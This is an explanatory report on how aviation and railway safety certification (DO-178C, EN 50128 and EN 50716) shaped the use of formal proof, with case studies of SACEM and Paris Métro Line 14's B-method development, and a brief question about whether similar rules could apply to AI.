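# How safety certification created demand for formal methods in aviation and rail, and whether it could for AI

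## What safety certification asks for and what formal methods offer

Safety certification is an authority's formal acceptance, based on submitted evidence, that a system meets the safety requirements for its use. An airliner needs it before it can carry passengers, and so does the equipment that keeps trains apart. Software now does much of the work in both, and it is hard to certify because its failures come from undetected mistakes rather than wear. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, developing and verifying software and hardware. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. Engineers can sometimes use them to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input.

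Most software companies do without formal proofs, but some makers of aircraft and train-control systems have paid for them on products in daily service. The dates make it doubtful that certification pushed them into it. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, whose developers proved its safety software, opened before the European railway software standard existed. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that Airbus had to agree its use of proof with the authorities as an alternative to the aviation standard then in force. If certification did create a market for proof in transport, similar rules might help artificial intelligence (AI) systems that come with proofs compete with those that do not.

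### Who does what

In aviation, the authority is a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. It approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Most of the detail on how to comply comes from standards bodies. For airborne software, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe jointly wrote DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) and issued it in December 2011. Authorities use it as the primary document for approving commercial aerospace software, according to *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, a company that sells compilers and proof tools.

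Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), EASA's guidance on airborne software, DO-178C is one acceptable way to comply. A developer may use another if it meets the regulations and provides an equivalent level of software safety, and if EASA approves it for that product. Either way, the developer (the "applicant" in aviation) is responsible for planning and doing the work, submitting the required records and providing any others that EASA requests.

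Rail certification has much the same parts as aviation's, arranged differently. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, publishes EN 50126 on general reliability and safety, EN 50128 on software and EN 50129 on electronic signalling systems. The newest edition of EN 50129, published in Britain as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), dates from May 2026. All three standards have much in common with IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions in electronic systems. An independent assessor examines the developer's evidence, and EN 50128 also calls for independence within the project between those who write the software and those who verify it. The buyer is typically a railway operator, which can add its own demands to the contract.

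*Applications of formal methods, modelling and testing strategies for safe software development* (Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi) describes the writing of a standard as a slow trade-off among manufacturers, certification bodies and operators. Manufacturers want low development costs but fear losing clients after an accident. Certification bodies are responsible for the verdict and give less weight to cost, while operators have to balance cost and safety. A new edition typically takes about ten years, which the paper gives as one reason the signalling industry is reluctant to adopt new techniques.

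### From a hazard to a DAL or SIL

Engineers begin the analysis by listing the aircraft's functions and asking how each could fail, alone or in combination with other failures. They classify each "failure condition" by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety rule for transport aeroplanes, sets a tolerable probability for each class. The class also determines the software's design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A to E and sets how much evidence the developer must produce.

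| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
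| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That set a combined limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults. Checking the total was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable record. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

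The target is strict but not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that it would give a fleet of 1,000 aircraft roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so a looser target would soon show up in the accident statistics.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) sets the same design target for rail, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, where a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths. The target is 10⁻⁷ where the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. "Directly" means without any further failure. The stricter target applies to functions such as automatic train protection (ATP), the part of train control that brakes a train going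 too fast or too far.

Rail uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead of DALs. They run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Under the 2007 guidance in *Railway applications*, the supplier analyses what could cause each hazard, divides the tolerable hazard rate among the functions involved and looks up the SIL in a table. SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. Software takes the SIL of the function it serves. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that, under IEC 61508, if developers cannot show that the critical part of a program is separable from the rest, the same SIL applies to the rest. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the critical part small and separate, which also makes it easier to prove correct.

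### Why testing cannot show one in a billion

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. Ladkin and Littlewood give the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one test rig and 342 years on a thousand.

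In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation for a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Testing one unit until a single failure was expected would take 1.14 million years, and testing ten thousand units at once would take 114 years. They noted that such systems are so expensive that more than ten are rarely available for testing.

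Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the testers detect every failure and that inputs in service follow the same distribution as inputs in the test. A repair also invalidates the earlier test time, since it may introduce a new fault, and only another long run can rule that out. Extrapolation doesn't help much either. Reliability growth models predict future failures from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from a real program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted the required failure rate, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

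Faster computers have since allowed far more tests on emulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but answer that other things are then in doubt, such as whether the test equipment can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Operating experience can supply the hours, but only after a system is in service. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated that SIL 4 railway equipment had accumulated about 710 million hours without a reported accident caused by its unsafe failure. He took this to support an accident rate no higher than 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 95% rule above gives a looser bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Both figures pool several different products as if they were one, and both count only accidents. Unsafe failures that hurt nobody mostly go unpublished, though Short knew of two or three. His sample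 included signalling systems older than the European standards, which he justified by arguing that the standards merely codified existing good practice.

Nobody can measure software's failure rate in advance, so authorities use a DAL or SIL instead of asking for one. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and allows "development assurance" instead, which means disciplined work on requirements, design and verification, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse. The European Commission likewise requires developers to control design faults by following the processes in recognised standards.

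Researchers disagree about whether that is good enough. Littlewood and Strigini object that authorities demand extreme reliability and then, because no one can demonstrate it, settle for a method that does not demonstrate it. Others have used the same arithmetic to defend the practice, arguing that asking for an impossible demonstration would achieve nothing. The accident record gives the defenders some support. Moy and Ledinot looked at the two decades after the previous version, DO-178B, appeared in 1992 and could find no deaths attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. Their finding does not cover accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong.

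### Rules about results, evidence and methods

A safety rule can require a particular result, kind of evidence or method, and each type of requirement affects the demand for proof differently.

The American rule on aircraft systems requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. How the applicant shows this is open to negotiation. The FAA's guidance describes one way, but following it is voluntary. A rule that sets only the required result creates no specific demand for proof, because applicants can weigh proof against every other way of convincing the authority, on cost as well as strength.

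DO-178C mainly specifies the kind of evidence a developer must produce. For each software level, it sets objectives, lists activities that can meet them, and describes the records that show they were met. Whether a proof saves money depends on certification credit, which is an authority's acceptance that one kind of evidence satisfies an objective and so replaces another. A developer who earns credit for a proof can drop the corresponding tests, but otherwise pays for both. Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

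A method rule specifies which technique a developer must use. A British defence standard once required formal methods. The technique tables in IEC 61508 and EN 50128 are almost method rules, but a developer may omit even a "highly recommended" technique by justifying the omission. Fantechi and colleagues stress that EN 50128 prescribes no particular development method. Method rules create demand most directly, but they also require companies to use the technique where it adds little.

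Any of these can be a mandate, meaning a rule or contract term that a product must meet before anyone may sell or use it. A voluntary standard can be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer who departs from it has to persuade the authority that the alternative is as safe.

### Three families of formal methods

Testing samples only a small part of a program's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take over half a million years. A proof can cover them all at once because it represents the inputs as symbols or sets.

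DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis. The model, which may be the source code itself, must have an exact mathematical meaning. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it is false, though it may raise false alarms. The supplement recognises three families of formal methods.

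In deductive proof, an engineer writes down what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. A tool turns the code and these conditions into mathematical statements called proof obligations, and a theorem prover tries to prove them all. Airbus has used deductive proof to replace some tests of individual C functions in the A380's software.

Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. For example, it can check whether a model of a railway junction ever reaches a state in which two conflicting routes both have a green signal.

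Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges of values instead of single ones. Astrée, a tool that uses this method, can prove that certain control programs never overflow a number or read past the end of an array.

Of the three families of formal methods, deductive proof takes the most skilled labour, because somebody has to write the conditions. Moy and Ledinot warn that tools from the other two often either fail to finish or produce too many false alarms. Astrée avoids these problems because its makers built it for a narrow class of software.

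### What a proof leaves open

A proof does not yield a failure rate, so it cannot fill the gap that testing leaves. Littlewood and Strigini treat it as evidence that a program may be perfect with respect to some property, which is a different claim from one failure in a billion hours. In certification, a proof can therefore serve as part of the evidence for a DAL or SIL. Even then it has limits, mostly due to factors outside the program.

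The specification may be wrong, and software proved to meet it will then contain the same mistake. Tools can check that a specification gives an output for every input, but according to Moy and Ledinot, formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding every missing requirement. People still have to review the requirements.

A proof's assumptions about the environment may be wrong. Many proofs depend on a sensor reading staying within a stated range, and somebody has to justify that range. Other assumptions go unnoticed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Nobody had offered a proof in that case, but a proof that relied on the developer's assurance would have been just as unreliable.

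A proof about source code also assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly and on time. For this reason, AdaCore notes, DO-333 still requires tests showing that the software works on its target computer, even where proof replaces most other tests. Littlewood and Strigini make the more general point that a proof is about a description of the product and its surroundings, not the product itself. A bridge designer can allow for differences between the description and the real bridge by using a thicker beam, but software has no dependable equivalent.

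Lastly, the tools may be faulty. A compiler can turn proven source code into wrong machine code, and a prover can accept a false statement. Aviation and rail standards both call for tool qualification, which is evidence that a tool is fit for the step it automates or replaces. They call for more evidence when the tool could insert an error than when it could only miss one. Qualifying a compiler takes so much effort that few developers do it. Airbus instead examined the compiler's output to make sure that what it had proved about the source code still held. The failure rate of such precautions is unknown. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how many "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

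## How the Paris transport operator required proof for Métro Line 14

In the 1980s Line A of the RER, the regional rail network that crosses Paris, was the most overloaded line in the city. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris Métro and part of the RER, could add capacity by building another line or running trains closer together. RATP and SNCF, the national railway, ordered an automatic train protection system called SACEM, which would cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, allowing 25% more trains. Drivers still operated the trains, but an on-board computer could apply the brakes.

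### SACEM and the errors that testing missed

SACEM was the first French railway system to give software a safety-critical role. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed RATP and the lead builder, GEC Alsthom, in April 1992. Pierre Chapront, a manager at GEC Alsthom, told them that the amount of new software had worried him and that exhaustive testing was impossible. Around 1980 he came across the computer scientist Tony Hoare's deductive method for proving programs correct, which the engineers applied to one procedure, or named block of code, at a time.

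The engineers did this by hand and found bugs, some of them safety-critical, but the work was very cumbersome. It also left them with three sets of proved software and no assurance that the sets were consistent with each other.

RATP was sceptical of formal proof at first, but its experience with SACEM changed its view. In *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (2016), Bonvoisin, who headed RATP's reliability and safety division, writes that validation had already ended when tests on the line revealed unsafe behaviour. Bonvoisin writes that a group of software experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method, then tried formal proof without any tool and fixed safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. In the presentation *B* (2001), Pelhate, the head of RATP's safety software workshop, puts the total at about twenty design and coding errors and says they delayed SACEM's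 entry into service by a year.

The accounts differ on the order of events. In the 1992 interviews, proof was part of the project from early on, and RATP asked for a new formal specification at the end to "validate the validation", which exposed 15 to 20 differences. The RATP accounts mention only the late effort. Both sources are probably describing the same exercise, since their counts are so close. The notation is also uncertain. Craigen and colleagues say the team used B, while Bonvoisin (2017) names Z, an older notation of Abrial's, in the slides *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*.

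The SACEM program still contained errors after its tests had finished, and RATP concluded that it could not rely on testing alone. SACEM did not isolate the effect of proof, however, because experts who spent months rereading the program might have found some of the same errors without any mathematics.

Craigen and colleagues put the formal methods effort at 120,000 hours for about 9,000 lines of verified code, or roughly 13 hours a line. The prototype and the commercial system together took 315,000 person-hours. GEC Alsthom reported no savings on testing, because the engineers tested the software as well as proving it. They limited the proof to the main functions and had to check timing by simulation.

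The French authorities had never dealt with a system like SACEM, so a special committee of ten people from RATP, SNCF, the French aviation authority and universities reviewed its safety file. Trains began running under SACEM in August 1988 and reached two-minute intervals in May 1989. RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in the system after 26 years of service.

### RATP funds a tool, then requires its use

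GEC Alsthom kept using proof after SACEM. By 1992 it had used B to specify, refine and prove the software of a train protection system for the Calcutta metro. It had also used B on a speed control system for SNCF, but the team gave up part of the proof to meet deadlines. The company saw formal methods partly as a safety argument for export customers. B was therefore already in some industrial use before RATP made it a condition of a contract.

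RATP's next project, Line 14, was harder. Known during development as Météor, it was to be the first driverless metro line in Paris. It opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations on 7.2 km of track, and in automatic mode its trains could run 85 seconds apart. The design also had to allow trains with drivers on the same track. On the driverless trains, passengers would depend on software for decisions that a driver had made on the RER.

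*The Big Picture*, by Lecomte, gives the troubled automation of a Lyon metro line as a further reason for caution. Lyon began the line in 1979 and decided to automate it during construction. The automatic pilot ran into budget and schedule problems, and the work lasted until 1992. Lecomte, who works for CLEARSY, the company that now develops the B tools, presents RATP's choice of B as a response to that failure, but RATP's own accounts give SACEM as the reason.

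At that point B had only prototype tools. GEC Alsthom (later Alstom) had worked with Abrial on a type checker, a generator of proof obligations and a theorem prover for its own use. In 1993 RATP began paying to turn tools of this kind into an industrial product, Atelier B. Lecomte describes a five-year programme worth €3 million, to which SNCF and the transport research institute INRETS also contributed. In 1995 RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for Line 14's automatic train protection. Matra had been one of the three companies that developed SACEM, so it already had some experience of proof.

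This requirement prescribed a method, and it came from the buyer, RATP. RATP was an unusual customer because it also had a part in certifying the safety of its trains. It had to help create the tool before it could reasonably demand the method. A supplier facing the same requirement alone would have had to absorb the cost of the tool or include it in its bid.

### How the B method works

Developers who use B write the program several times, starting with a short mathematical description and ending with something close to ordinary code. At each stage, they prove that the new version behaves as the previous one specifies. The example below uses simplified notation and a toy version of a real railway rule, that two trains must never occupy the same section of track.

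The developer begins with an abstract machine, which consists of data and the operations that can change it. Here the data is a function *at*, where *at(t)* is the section that train *t* occupies. For simplicity, each train fits inside one section.

```
MACHINE    Track
VARIABLE   at
INVARIANT  if t and u are different trains, at(t) ≠ at(u)
OPERATION  move(t, s) =
             if no train is in s
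             then at(t) := s
             else change nothing
```

The invariant is the safety rule, a condition that must hold at the start and after every operation. At this stage the developer states only what has to happen, so the machine does not specify how a computer should find out whether a section is empty.

Atelier B then generates proof obligations, including that the trains start in different sections and that *move* preserves the invariant. A proof of the second assumes that the invariant holds before the move and considers any two trains afterwards. If neither moved, their sections are unchanged and still differ. If one moved, it is now in *s*, and the other cannot be there because the operation checked that *s* was empty. The invariant therefore holds for any number of trains and any layout of sections.

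If the developer forgets the check, the proof requires the other train to be somewhere other than *s*, but nothing in the machine guarantees that. The obligation is false, so it cannot be proved. A developer who sees an unproved obligation does not know at first whether the program is wrong or the prover needs help. Working that out is much of the labour in B, and it is also how developers find mistakes.

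The next step is refinement, in which the developer replaces abstract data or operations with something closer to a program. Checking every train to see whether a section is empty would be slow, so the developer adds a table called *busy*, with one true-or-false entry for each section.

```
move(t, s) =
  if busy(s) = false then
    busy(at(t)) := false;
    busy(s) := true;
    at(t) := s
```

The developer must also state how the table relates to the original data. Here, *busy(s)* is true exactly when some train is in *s*. The new proof obligations are that the detailed operation does only what the abstract one allows, and that this relationship still holds after the operation runs.

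The two versions make the same decision, because *busy(s)* is false exactly when no train is in *s*. After a move, the table correctly shows *s* as busy. It also shows the train's old section as free, which is correct only if no other train was in it, as the abstract machine's invariant guarantees. If the programmer forgot to clear the old entry, the table would show an empty section as occupied and the proof would fail. That bug would gradually block the line, though it would not cause a collision.

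A large development has many such machines, and one can use the operations of another, which keeps each proof fairly small. Refinement continues until the program uses only B0, the part of the language that a tool can translate directly into a conventional programming language. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) explains that a specification in B has no loops or sequences of instructions, while an implementation may have both but can use only data types that a computer can store. For Line 14, the tool translated B0 into Ada.

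The toy example assumes that *at* records where the trains really are, and much of the work on Line 14 went into establishing this. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how sensors detected trains on fairly long stretches of track, which the software divided into shorter "virtual blocks". In each computing cycle, the software used the sensors, the trains' position messages and the previous cycle's result to work out which blocks might be occupied. A proof can establish that the program does this calculation as specified, but not that a sensor is working.

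### What Matra proved and which tests it dropped

The safety software for Line 14 had 1,150 B components. Atelier B generated 27,800 proof obligations for them, about one for every four lines of B, and Matra proved them all. The prover handled more than 90% automatically, and engineers had to guide it through the rest. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) puts the manual share at 8.1%, or about 2,250 obligations.

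Published counts of the code differ, though less than they first appear to. Pelhate gives 115,000 lines of B, as do Boulanger and Gallardo; all three wrote from RATP within a few years of the opening. Lecomte's "over 110 000" is consistent with that figure and looks like a rounding of it. For Ada, Pelhate and Lecomte give 86,000 lines, while others give 150,000. Boulanger and Gallardo say the larger figure includes both the code generated from B and data. In slides, Bonvoisin attributes all 150,000 lines to B, seemingly using the same total loosely.

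Matra did no unit testing of the proved code, meaning that it did not test each small piece separately. Sources disagree about integration tests, which check that pieces work together. Boulanger and Gallardo say that Matra kept only functional tests, in which engineers run the complete software and check what it does, but ter Beek and colleagues say that integration tests remained. Pelhate's diagram of the process may explain the disagreement. It includes integration tests between B software and software written in other ways, but none between B components, where proof already covers the connection.

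Unlike SACEM's builders, Matra could offset the cost of proof with savings from tests it no longer had to run. Pelhate judged that the overall cost was about the same as for conventionally developed and tested software, and that quality and safety were better. But he gives no figures for hours or budget, and RATP had paid for much of the tool separately. By 2001 Matra was using B on all its projects, including for parts that did not affect safety, which is better evidence that the method was affordable.

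### The errors found afterwards

The best-known claim about Line 14 is that nobody found a bug in the safety software once the proof was complete. Lecomte says this held through functional tests, integration tests, trials on the line and years of service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007 and, according to Lecomte, in 2010. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification since it entered service.

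According to RATP's validation team, the operator's policy was to check safety software a second time, independently of the supplier and with different methods. Before the line opened, RATP's engineers read the specifications, listed properties the system had to satisfy and built a separate model of each safety function. They then ran tests on the real equipment connected to a simulator, and used the models to decide whether the results were correct. One property was that the train positions calculated by the trackside computers had to match the trains' actual positions.

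The team produced 23 models and ran more than 5,000 tests. It made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety software, across three versions of three applications. Boulanger and Gallardo report that Matra corrected every safety-critical anomaly before releasing the final version.

These figures do not necessarily contradict the claim of no bugs after proof. The team worked alongside the developers, so it may have found many of the anomalies in versions that Matra had not finished proving. Others may have been errors in the requirements, which proved code would reproduce. Boulanger and Gallardo do not break down the 110 by cause or date, so their paper does not show how many were in code that Matra had already proved. Claude Hennebert, an RATP manager, made a more cautious claim in 1998, saying "the software was almost perfect the first time", as quoted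 in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

Reviewers' 400 criticisms of the specifications used to build the formal models are at least as informative as the 110 anomalies. Lecomte attributes the success of Line 14 to the effort put into the system as a whole. He contrasts it with a later project in which engineers reconstructed a train protection system from old wired circuits and proved all of the new software. The train still could not stop precisely at a station, because the specification did not describe software that would make it do so.

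Data was another source of error. Matra wrote the program to work on any line and kept the description of Line 14 separate, including the track layout, the characteristics of the trains and various constants. The proofs assumed that this data had certain properties, so they would not have revealed a wrong entry for a section of track, which could have made a correct program fail. To check those properties, RATP converted the data that Matra's tool had produced for each computer back into a description of the line and compared the result with the original. That step alone exposed "a great many errors", in Boulanger and Gallardo's words.

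The service record therefore supports combining methods, with proof replacing some tests and independent testers checking the rest. It doesn't show how Line 14 would have performed with proof alone. Even RATP, the customer most committed to proof, paid for thousands of tests.

### The proved protection and the unproved driving software

RATP required B for train protection, and Matra used it for all the safety-critical application software. This software located trains, supervised their speed, determined how far each could go, applied the brakes and exchanged commands with signalling equipment and platform doors. Matra did not use B for the automatic train operation software, which drives the trains.

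The driving software controls when the train accelerates, how fast it runs and where it begins braking so that the doors line up with the platform. It has to balance comfort, punctuality and energy use, so a single correct answer is hard to define. The protection software has the narrower job of calculating a point that the train must not pass and checking that the train can still stop before it.

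The protection software's central check is whether the train can stop before a limit ahead. A train travelling at speed *v*, with brakes that take a time *r* to respond and can then be relied on to slow it at a rate *b*, needs a distance of *vr* + *v*²/2*b* to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a one-second response and a deceleration of one metre per second squared, that comes to 20 + 200 = 220 metres. The software need not intervene if the limit is 250 metres ahead, but it has to brake immediately if the limit is 220 metres ahead. A real system makes the same kind of comparison but must also allow for gradients and for errors in measured speed and position.

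The driving software can set any speed within that limit. If a fault makes it accelerate towards a train ahead, the protection software applies the brakes, which should prevent a collision, though the train may jolt, run late or stop short of the platform. The developers did not have to prove that the train would always be driven well. Bonvoisin's diagram of such a system marks the limit of movement and the speed envelope as "vital", the railway term for safety-critical, but not the target for stopping at a station.

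The computers on Line 14 had the same separation. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* lists three applications on each computer, one for safety, one for ordinary functions and one for communication. Only the safety application came from the B models. This arrangement works only if the other applications cannot interfere with the safety application or override its control of the brakes.

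The proof also did not cover some software beneath the safety application. Pelhate notes that B applied to sequential, uninterrupted code and did not deal with real-time behaviour or basic software, such as the programs that read inputs. Line 14's design suited this restriction because the safety program ran in fixed cycles that nothing could interrupt.

Trains with drivers were a further exception. The software could enforce the limit itself on an automatic train, but it could only send signals to a driver, who could ignore an order to stop. The safety of trains with drivers therefore still depended partly on human obedience, which no proof about the software could guarantee.

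### Guarding against hardware faults

A proved program can still produce a wrong answer if the computer running it fails. Electrical interference might change a stored number, or a worn component might make the processor add incorrectly. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), a paper by Line 14's developers, explains that Matra combined B with a "Vital Coded Processor" for this reason. RATP had first used the coded processor on SACEM.

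The program stores numbers in a form that makes most corruption detectable. In a simple version, it multiplies every number by 97. It stores 5 as 485 and 7 as 679, which add up to 1,164, or 97 × 12. If a fault changes any single binary digit of that result, the new number is no longer a multiple of 97, so a check will detect it. A random wrong value would pass the check about once in 97 times, so practical systems use a much larger multiplier.

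Multiplication alone would not reveal that the processor had fetched the wrong variable, or an old value of the right one, because the number would still be a multiple of 97. A coded processor therefore also gives each variable its own signature and adds a marker that changes with each cycle. The equipment can then detect both faults without a second computer repeating the calculation.

*RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (Chartier, 2007) treats the coded processor as protection against hardware errors and formal methods as protection against mistakes in software. The coded processor cannot catch a wrong formula in the program, because a working processor would calculate the wrong answer and encode it correctly. When the equipment detects a hardware error, it does not need to recover the right answer, because RATP's main safety measure is to stop all the trains and cut the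 traction power.

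## Railway standards and tenders after Line 14

Railway projects at first shaped the software standard EN 50128, which did not exist when RATP required B for Line 14 in 1995. IEC 61508, the general standard behind it, was also unfinished, and its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), was still a draft two years later. The first edition of the railway standard, CENELEC's *EN 50128* (2001), was approved in November 2000. The railway standards adapt IEC 61508 and take account of successful projects, including SACEM and Line 14, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards*. Fantechi and colleagues also credit the success of B with influencing EN 50128.

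### How the standards rate techniques

IEC 61508 and EN 50128 both contain tables that list techniques and rate each one for each SIL. A draft of IEC 61508 "highly recommended" formal proof for SIL 4 modules, according to the slides *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*. EN 50128 has five ratings, which AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* summarises:

| Rating | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Use the technique |
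| Highly recommended | Use it, or explain the choice of an alternative |
| Recommended | Consider it, usually as part of a package |
| No rating | Nothing |
| Not recommended | Avoid it, or explain why it is needed |

The 2011 edition recommends formal methods and formal proof at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who replaces a highly recommended technique with something else must explain why in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to. The independent assessor may then accept or reject the alternative.

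Developers also have an easier route, because the tables list approved combinations of techniques. Under EN 50716, which CENELEC published in November 2023 as the successor to EN 50128, the assessor must accept any approved combination and check only that the developer applied it correctly.

Formal methods matter less in these combinations than their rating suggests. Boulanger, of the French certification body CERTIFER, reproduces the tables from the final draft of the 2011 edition in his slides. For software design at SIL 3 or 4, the levels that cover software that stops trains from colliding, the approved combination is a modular approach, well-defined components, coding standards, a strongly typed programming language, and either formal methods or modelling. State diagrams and data flow diagrams both count as modelling. A supplier could therefore use state diagrams instead of formal methods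 and still have an approved combination.

The standards give testing a stronger position than formal proof. Fantechi and colleagues note that EN 50128 makes black-box testing mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. This kind of testing compares a component's outputs with its requirements without looking at the code. EN 50716 has two approved combinations of techniques for checking components at these levels. One is formal proof, testing and a measure of test coverage. The other replaces formal proof with static analysis, which means examining the code without running it and can include design reviews. Suppliers must therefore test the software under either combination, but they can choose the one without formal proof.

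This seems to conflict with Line 14, where Matra did no unit testing of proved code. According to Boulanger, later projects using B or SCADE, a graphical tool for designing control software, also replaced component tests and software integration tests with proof, but still tested the complete software. EN 50716 makes this possible by letting developers reach the coverage target while testing the integrated program. But Boulanger writes that assessors still face the questions of what should replace the coverage measure if proof replaces tests, and how a developer can guarantee that the proved properties cover the whole model.

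### Whether formal methods were mandatory

In their 2026 history of the field, ter Beek and colleagues write that EN 50128 was the first such guideline to include formal methods among the mandatory techniques for the highest safety integrity levels (SILs). Bonvoisin, writing for RATP, says the standard highly recommended formal methods but did not forbid development based entirely on testing.

Bonvoisin is right. The standard rates black-box testing as "mandatory", but not formal methods or formal proof. The 2026 history is also inconsistent, since its section on interlockings says that the standards "strongly recommended" formal methods. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi, who helped write the history, used the correct rating a year earlier in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems* (2025).

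Because formal methods were only "highly recommended" for SIL 4 software, suppliers could keep an existing process that assessors already accepted instead of investing in proof. A mandatory rating would have forced every supplier to learn a formal method or leave the market.

### What EN 50716 changed

National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw EN 50128. Its successor also covers software on board trains, which previously had a separate standard, and adds guidance on development cycles and modelling. Ter Beek and colleagues say in their history that the new standard confirms the earlier recommendations on formal methods and puts more emphasis on modelling.

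The tables changed more. In 2011, the tables for requirements, architecture and design each had a row for formal methods. EN 50716 drops all three rows and lists formal methods only as a kind of modelling, alongside nine others with the same rating at SIL 3 and 4, including decision tables and sequence diagrams. The developer has to choose at least one. At SIL 1 and 2, formal methods rose from "recommended" to "highly recommended", but so did most of the alternatives.

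In EN 50716, formal proof kept its own row in the table of techniques for checking components. The standard also highly recommends it for checking configuration data at SIL 3 and 4, though neither approved combination of techniques for data includes it. The introduction says that nobody yet knows how to show that complex safety software is free of faults, especially specification and design faults. The architecture table rates machine learning "not recommended" at every SIL.

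The IEC has moved towards more detail on formal methods. The term is vague as a table entry because it covers everything from a precise notation to a complete proof of the code. IEC (2024), a companion specification to IEC 61508 for developers, therefore lists particular mathematical techniques and the properties each can assure. This helps suppliers who have already chosen proof to present their evidence more clearly, but gives other suppliers little new reason to choose proof.

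### RATP loses the power to require B

In the early 2000s RATP began renewing the control systems of its older metro lines. Only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used B, and Siemens had acquired the method with Matra's business. European procurement rules required fair competition for public contracts, so RATP concluded that it could no longer require B as it had for Line 14.

RATP, which had previously prescribed a method, now asked suppliers in its tenders to prove the required level of safety with B or with another method of "equivalent proving capacity". A bidder who chose another method had to demonstrate the equivalence.

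Some suppliers responded with semi-formal methods, such as SCADE or Petri nets, a notation for processes that run at the same time. Bonvoisin calls a tool semi-formal if it can use an underlying mathematical model to check designs and generate code but does not prove that the software is safe. He does not explain how a method without proof could satisfy a clause about proving capacity. He attributes the outcome to the procurement rules and EN 50128, which recommended formal methods but treated test-based development as equally legitimate.

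Boulanger's list of projects shows how the contracts turned out on four lines:

| Paris Métro line | On the train | Beside the track | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B (Siemens) | SCADE with a proof tool (Ansaldo) | 2009 |
| 1 | B (Siemens) | B (Siemens) | 2011 |
| 5 | SCADE (Areva) | B (Siemens) | 2011 |
| 13 | SCADE (Thales) | SCADE (Thales) | 2013 |

Siemens supplied all the equipment developed with B. The clause kept B acceptable for Siemens, which had already invested in learning it, but did not lead any of the other three suppliers on these lines to adopt it.

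### PERF, or proving the software afterwards

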